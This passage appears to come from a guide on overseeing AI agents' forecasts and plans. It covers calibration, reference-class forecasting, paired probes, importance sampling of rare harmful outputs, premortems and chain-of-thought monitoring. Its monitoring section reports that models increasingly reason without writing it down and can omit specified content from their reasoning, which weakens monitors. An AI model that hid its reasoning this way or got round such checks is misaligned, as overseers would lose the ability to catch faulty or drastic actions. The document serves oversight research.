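This calculation assumes that every candidate, including the chosen one, is equally likely to be the random draw. It also assumes that both plans start from the same situation and are judged by the same test of success, and that the first run does not affect the second. The result carries over to real use only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the agent plans the same way on both.

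Random error may not account for all 12 points. If the model consistently overrates ambitious plans, and those tend to get the highest forecasts, the 12 points include that error too. When the forecasts come from random rollouts, the overseer can separate the two kinds of error by forecasting the chosen plans again with new rollouts. Suppose the new forecasts average 73 per cent, which leaves a gap of 13 points. Then 7 of the 12 points came from random error that didn't recur, and the other 5 came from errors that recur in the model's forecasts, like the missing wall in the maze.

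A difference between two gaps is harder to measure than either gap alone. With 100 plans in each group, each gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference has a standard error of about √(5² + 5²), or 7 points. The 95 per cent interval around a difference of 12 points then runs from −2 to 26, so selection may have added nothing. With 400 plans in each group, the interval would run from about 5 to 19. Using the same tasks for both groups narrows it further if, when one plan for a task fails, the other usually fails too.

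### Failures too rare to appear in the log

An agent that ignores a 1 per cent risk of disaster has a mean gap of only one point, and its log may contain no disaster at all. Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a serious failure. As with rollouts that all miss a rare branch, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where *p* is the true failure rate. It equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

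so at 95 per cent confidence, the record still allows a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In the earlier example, an agent that stood to gain 1 or lose 999 had to fail less than 0.1 per cent of the time to come out ahead on average. Showing this from its record alone would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

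The formula also assumes that future runs will be like the past ones. An agent's record of 3,000 small payments in one currency is much weaker evidence about a large payment in another.

### Rescaling the forecasts

The simplest use of a log is to correct later forecasts, which engineers call recalibration. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for its finished work averaged 73 per cent against a success rate of 35 per cent, so multiplying each one by 35/73 would make their average match the success rate. But AUROC would stay at 0.58, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. The same is true of any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order.

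Recalibration can therefore change whether an agent acts, but not which plan it prefers. Here it lowers even a forecast of 100 per cent to 48 per cent. If a failure loses twice what a success gains, a change is worth making only when its chance of success is above two-thirds, so the agent declines every change. It no longer loses on average, but it also gives up the third of its changes that would have worked.

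A correction for chosen plans must also be estimated from chosen plans. In the two-sample audit, a correction based on the random plans would remove only 8 of the chosen plans' 20 points of optimism, leaving them overrated by 12.

To rank plans better, a forecaster needs more information about each one. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways of forecasting whether an agent's run had succeeded. Recalibrated probabilities of the agent's output were the worst at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Methods that used the network's internal activity had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment.

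### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view, and it starts from past outcomes instead of the agent's own forecast. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results and places the new project within that distribution.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

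Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2003 and 2004. Of 172 finished road projects, 80 per cent had cost no more than 32 per cent above their estimates. A planner who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 per cent, which turns a £100 million estimate into £132 million. For rail projects, the planner adds 57 per cent.

The method's first practical use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for risk. The method raised this to £400 million for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun can't refute a forecast that gave a one in five chance of going over budget. The consultants had said that their figure was probably low, because the standard additions were for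 projects at a later stage of planning.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large British transport projects that used the method. They exceeded their budgets by 5 per cent on average, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. The budgets were set to have a 50 per cent chance of being sufficient, and 62 per cent of the projects stayed within them. Budgets for 68 American projects, set without the method, were meant to have a 70 per cent chance of being sufficient, but only 53 per cent of the projects stayed within them.

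With only 39 projects, the difference between 62 and 50 per cent could be due to chance, but the American shortfall is too large for that to be likely. The fall from 38 to 5 per cent is harder to interpret because the earlier study covered a different set of projects and Park left out cancelled ones, which include many of the worst. The British results also ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. The method adds the same percentage to every project in a class, so, like recalibration, it corrects the average without showing which projects will go wrong.

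Some planners understate costs on purpose to win funding. Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little there unless someone penalised misleading forecasts, whereas Kahneman thought it would help if an independent body did the checking. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, although the study couldn't separate deliberate underestimates from honest ones. An AI agent that had learned to get its plans approved might also inflate its forecasts, but an overseer who forecasts from the record doesn't have to trust the agent's own.

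The wider evidence is mixed. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results, with exceptions. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method screened out some loss-making projects but also some worthwhile ones, and brought no overall economic gain. Some critics also argue that overruns come more from the complexity of large projects than from optimism. If they are right, adding a margin to estimates still corrects for the average overrun but doesn't address its cause.

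### Choosing the class

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice of class as "both art and science", and finding past projects with valid data as the hardest part. A coding agent's log solves much of the data problem but not the choice. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug in an accounting program, and its log offers three possible classes:

| Reference class | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
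|---|---|---|---|
| All past tasks | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 37–43% |
| Bug fixes in the same programming language | 30 of 50 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Bug fixes in this program | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40–100% |

The narrowest class is the most relevant but has too few cases to rely on. A compromise is to count the broad class as a few extra cases. If the broad class, with its 40 per cent success rate, counts as ten tasks, four of them successes, the forecast for this program becomes (4 + 4) / (4 + 10), or 57 per cent. This is the shrinkage described earlier, applied to success rates. The number of extra cases should depend on how much success rates vary between programs, which the overseer has to estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a similar method, combining a reference class with a detailed model of the project, had a lower error than either alone.

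The last step, placing the new project within its class, can bring the bias back, because a planner may decide that this project is safer than the others. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) stresses that such an adjustment needs objective evidence. An agent's record also becomes less relevant when its developer replaces the underlying model.

### Training confidence on final outcomes

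An agent can also learn from outcomes directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, a small language model stated at every step how likely it was to complete the task. Training rewarded each statement according to how the attempt ended. If *c* is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main version of the reward included the term

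1 − (c − Y)²

Honest answers get the highest average score. If the real chance is 20 per cent, the average score is 0.84 for stating 20 per cent and 0.48 for stating 80 per cent.

Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three text-based environments: household tasks, text games and online shopping. The last column shows the AUROC of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

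| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple predictor did better in two of the three environments, probably because failed attempts run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. But the agent had learned more than this, since its AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 with the effects of step number and length removed.

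A further experiment on the household tasks trained the agent on several of its own live attempts at each task. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, its AUROC for this rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not clearly become better at telling successful from failing attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, its AUROC for that was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In the text games, the agent did get better at telling such attempts apart early on, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole attempt.

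An agent with this training could hand its hardest tasks to a person before starting. But a planner has to compare plans for the same task, and the evidence of improvement is weakest for those comparisons.

Finished attempts are easier to tell apart. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times, then had models read the logs and pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt for 65 per cent of the tasks, compared with 42 per cent for a random pick and 85 per cent for a perfect one. Choosing among finished attempts helps only when the agent can make several and discard the failures.

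### Adding real results where forecasts are highest

New results can also correct the simulator. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* describes a system in which one language model, the proposer, suggests changes to the training of other language models. A second model, the predictor, estimates how much each change will help, guided by 100 real results in its prompt. The proposer is trained on these estimates, so it learns to propose more of whatever the predictor overrates. The researchers therefore paused the proposer's training three times, each time running 31 to 38 of the highest-rated new proposals and adding the real results to the predictor's prompt.

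Some proposals changed how much text a model called NanoChat processes in each training update. The predictor wrongly rated this change as helpful. In a version of the system with fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that made this change grew from about 30 to 79 per cent. In the corrected system, the researchers ran seven such proposals, and five made NanoChat worse. The predictor then rated the change as harmful, and the share fell to 8 per cent.

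Adding new results to the predictor's records improved its ranking of proposals, which recalibration did not. With fixed records, the predictor ordered 72 per cent of pairs of proposals correctly early in training but only 37 per cent by the end, which is worse than guessing. With updated records, it still ordered 61 per cent correctly at the end. The two versions had by then produced different proposals, so the researchers also tested both sets of records on the same late proposals. The predictor ordered 46 per cent of pairs correctly with the old records and 61 per cent with the new ones, so the improvement came from the new records.

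The results also depended on which proposals the researchers ran. When they chose proposals at random instead of by rating, the average real gain on new tasks fell from 17.1 to 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The first random batch contained none of the harmful NanoChat changes, so the predictor kept recommending them for longer. The batch did include a change to another family of models that happened to work on the one task where the researchers tried it. The predictor began to favour that change, which later made up 53 per cent of the proposals for new tasks in that family and did harm on average.

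An audit needs a random sample of plans, not just the ones the model rates highest. Results from the highest-rated plans show how much the model overrates those plans, but not how much it overrates plans in general. And if the model wrongly gives a good plan a low rating, nobody runs the plan, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

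## Looking for bias before the agent acts

A prediction log can't help with an agent's first irreversible action, because the result comes only after the action. An overseer can still test the agent beforehand with cases where they already know what a good forecast would look like. For example, the agent's predicted chance of success should drop sharply when someone removes something the plan depends on.

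### Changing the action so that it should fail

In a paired probe, a model makes two predictions from the same starting situation, one for an action that works and one for a version of that action altered so that it should fail. If the model predicts success both times, its predictions don't account for the alteration. Yang and colleagues tested robot world models this way, and most did badly.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a score for how well a model predicts the effect of a small change in the action. If Δ is the real difference between the two outcomes and Δ̂ is the predicted difference, the score is

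‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

where the bars stand for the size of a difference. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1. Suppose a harder push moves a cube 4 cm further, but the model predicts only 1 cm further. The score is then 3/4. If the model also places the cube 10 cm too far to the left after both pushes, the score stays the same, because that error cancels out in the subtraction.

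Gaggar and colleagues retrained the part of TD-MPC2 that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions each time. One version learned from an expert policy and another from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16 per cent more accurately in a cube-pushing task and 48 per cent more accurately in a peg-insertion task. Measuring accuracy on changed actions requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so the method doesn't yet work on real robots. Gaggar and colleagues also leave open whether a better score on this measure leads to better plans.

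A model's prediction should sometimes stay the same when the action changes. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, replaced commands in a two-dimensional simulation of soft objects. This always changed how the objects moved, but in 41.5 per cent of cases the images one step later were identical, so the correct prediction was the same for both commands. In the 579 cases where the images differed most, the predictions should have differed too, but those of two trained models typically moved only about 7 and 15 per cent as far as the real outcomes did (0.5 and 2 per cent in squared distance, the measure Subramanian uses). The same models responded strongly to changes in the starting state, so the weakness was in how they used the action.

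The overseer also has to make sure that the altered action really fails. In the CureWM experiments, most altered sequences still succeeded when carried out. An overseer can run the alterations in a simulator first, or choose one that makes success impossible, such as never closing the gripper. Yang and colleagues add that a model needs to produce coherent videos before the test is informative, since a model that can't show a recognisable success may look unbiased.

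*Kairos* (2026) describes a world model for robots. Its planned future work includes testing several actions from one situation and checking whether the model ranks them in the right order.

### Probes for agents that work in text

Overseers could extend paired probes to language-model agents, though this is still a proposal. Suppose an agent forecasts an 85 per cent chance that it can move a train booking to another day. The overseer copies the task, removes the agent's permission to edit bookings, and asks for a forecast in a new session. The correct forecast is now close to zero. A forecast of 80 per cent would show that the agent hardly takes its permissions into account. A forecast of 40 per cent would show that it noticed the problem but still overrates its chances. A third version with an irrelevant change, such as a different page colour, would show how much the forecast varies by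 chance.

The overseer should note the missing permission in a settings file that the agent ought to read before it starts. Announcing it in the prompt would make the test too easy.

To test whether an agent neglects its opponents, an overseer needs a rival whose behaviour they control. For example, an agent with £300 to spend at an auction could face a program that always bids £1 more than the agent, up to £500. The agent can't win, so if it confidently forecasts that it will, it has left out the rival or misjudged it.

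Paired probes can reveal a success prior, or neglect of a particular cause of failure if the overseer thought to test for it. They also miss the selection effect, since a forecast may respond correctly to every change and still be too high because the planner chose the best-looking of a hundred plans.

### Making rare branches appear more often

Importance sampling estimates how often a model produces a rare outcome without waiting for that outcome to turn up by chance. It draws samples from an altered distribution in which the outcome is common, then gives each sample a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p(x) be the original probability of outcome *x* and q(x) its probability in the altered distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if *x* is the rare outcome and 0 otherwise. With *k* samples from the altered distribution, the estimated probability is

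(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The altered distribution must give some probability to every form of the rare outcome that the original allows, or the estimate will leave some forms out.

In the earlier example, a risky plan gained 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and lost 2,000 in the other one, while a safe plan always gained 5. Suppose a planner makes the loss appear in half of its rollouts. Each loss then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each gain has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 15 of 30 rollouts show the loss, the estimated probability of a loss is 15 × 0.02 / 30 = 0.01, and the estimated return is

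(15 × 1.98 × 10 − 15 × 0.02 × 2,000) / 30 = −10.1

Both are exactly right. The number of losses varies between sets of rollouts, but the planner prefers the risky plan only if it draws seven or fewer losses, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time. With 30 ordinary rollouts, it made that mistake 74 per cent of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often language models give a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that made harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, had another model judge which were harmful, and weighted them by the formula above. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary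 samples would contain a harmful answer only about 5 per cent of the time.

The unsafe version can't differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, a few samples may carry nearly all the weight and make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer.

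Their results also show that testing each request once can miss many harmful answers. When the model Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. An estimate for one situation may therefore not hold for a similar one.

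An overseer could use the method to estimate how often an agent would take a drastic action, such as deleting a backup to free disk space. That would go beyond the published tests, which covered single answers from models that don't reason first. The method requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) and a reliable judge.

These estimates describe the model's outputs, not events in the world. If an agent's world model gives a payment a one-in-10,000 chance of failing when the real chance is one in 100, even perfect importance sampling would return one in 10,000. Like extra rollouts, it can't find a branch that the world model lacks.

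An estimate of zero can also mean that the search failed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Importance-sampling methods that searched for inputs leading to the event often found none and returned zero.

Parulekar and Liu instead used multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose an agent opens the storage settings in one run out of ten, selects the backup in one out of ten of those cases, and then deletes it in one out of ten of those. The probability of all three is

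0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With 100 runs at each stage, each starting from a situation reached in the previous stage, the overseer would see about ten examples per stage. If all 300 runs started from the beginning instead, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of them contained a deletion.

Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depended on how errors were penalized. Under a scoring rule that penalized underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better than their own. An overseer deciding whether to allow an irreversible action is in a similar position, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disaster.

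### Imagining that the plan has already failed

People sometimes look for missing branches by imagining that a plan has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein described this exercise, the premortem, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team that their project has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then the members take turns reading theirs aloud. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts, because everyone has been told to find some.

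Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event as past improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30 per cent. The study doesn't support that claim, because it didn't test whether the reasons were correct. Its participants explained events that were past or future, and certain or uncertain. They wrote longer explanations for certain events, with more specific incidents, but whether the event was past or future made little difference.

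In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing the plan's strengths and weaknesses. But nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

These results fit Koehler's account of explanation, but the students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study hardly changed their forecasts after writing a worst case. The results may differ because people doing a premortem assume the plan has failed, whereas a worst case is only a possibility. They may also differ because the people in the flu study were judging somebody else's plan.

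In the closest test on language models, Kaddour and colleagues prompted models to look for bugs. This lowered every model's forecasts but made GPT-5.2-Codex no better at telling good work from bad. A premortem prompt could be worse in this respect, because the model has to explain how every plan failed, including the good ones. The overseer should therefore pay more attention to the faults the model names, which someone can check, than to its lower forecast.

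An overseer could test such a prompt by running it on past plans with known outcomes and counting how many of the named faults were real. For a new plan, several different models may produce a more varied list of faults than several copies of one model, which tend to make the same errors. In a human premortem, people write down reasons the plan might fail separately for much the same purpose.

Imagining that a plan has failed can bring up a branch or a rival that the model has information about but left out of the plan. It can't supply information that the model lacks, and it doesn't show how likely each fault is.

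### Reading the agent's reasoning

A plan's omissions may also be visible in the agent's chain of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes ordinary mistakes among the things monitoring should catch. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

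Someone looking for biased planning could check whether the agent's reasoning covers the likely result of each action, what happens if a step fails, and how other people might respond. If the booking agent plans to cancel the old ticket and then buy a new one, but never mentions that the new train might sell out in between, that omission is worth investigating before the agent cancels anything.

If a branch is missing from the text, the agent may still have considered it, because a model can work some things out without writing them down. This is becoming more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

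The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that recent models can solve harder problems without written working than earlier ones could. They are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they find this hard to keep up over very long texts. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

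OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models improve.

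For planning biases, reasoning that the agent doesn't write down is probably a bigger problem than the agent's control over what it writes, because an agent that honestly overrates its plan has no reason to hide anything.

Written reasoning can also pass a bias on to whoever reads it, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's monitor of Mythos 5. An overseer could therefore have one monitor read the reasoning and another judge the actions without seeing the reasoning.

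### Combining the checks

The checks need different amounts of work. An overseer can run paired probes and importance sampling on a new version of a model before deploying it, and repeat them for especially risky actions. Lists of faults and written reasoning are specific to a plan, so someone has to examine them for each one. Fresh rollouts of the chosen plan can reveal some of the selection effect. Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a warning sign, though it sometimes stays low while errors grow.

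Adding checks catches more bad plans but also stops more good ones. Suppose 30 of 100 plans are bad, and each of three checks flags half of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones. The table shows what happens if the agent carries out only plans that no check flags.

| Checks | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Share of remaining plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 19% |
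| Three checks with independent errors | 26 of 30 | 19 of 70 | 7% |
| Three checks with identical errors | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 19% |

These figures are invented, and real checks will fall somewhere between the last two rows. If a premortem prompt and a monitor both run on the planner's own model, they are likely to miss the same things. A paired probe is more independent because the overseer sets the right answer.

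An agent may still be able to use part of a flagged plan. If the model's predictions are reliable for a few steps but not for many, the agent can carry out the first few, observe the result and plan again. This is sensible only if the agent can stop safely at that point. For example, an agent that has cancelled one ticket but not yet bought its replacement is worse off than before it started.

If success depends on something the agent can find out, it should gather that information first. In the earlier example, a software change gained 1 if it worked and lost 2 if it failed, and only 35 per cent worked, so installing every change lost 0.95 on average. Suppose a trial in an isolated copy costs 0.1 and shows whether the change works. The agent then installs only those that do, and the average result is

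0.35 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.25

An overconfident agent may decide that the trial is not worthwhile. If it believes its chance of success is 97 per cent, it expects to gain 0.91 without the trial and only 0.87 with it. The overseer should therefore decide when a trial is necessary, instead of letting the agent decide based on its own forecast.

Handing the decision to a person makes most sense when the action is irreversible, the possible loss is large or would affect outsiders, and no practical trial would settle the question. It also makes sense when the forecast has failed a relevant probe and there is no good record of similar tasks to use instead.

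An experiment by He and colleagues showed that a person who receives only the plan may not notice the problem. The overseer's software should therefore also pass on what the checks found, such as a forecast that stayed at 85 per cent after the agent lost its permission to edit bookings. The software should hold the action until the person answers, and treat silence as a refusal.
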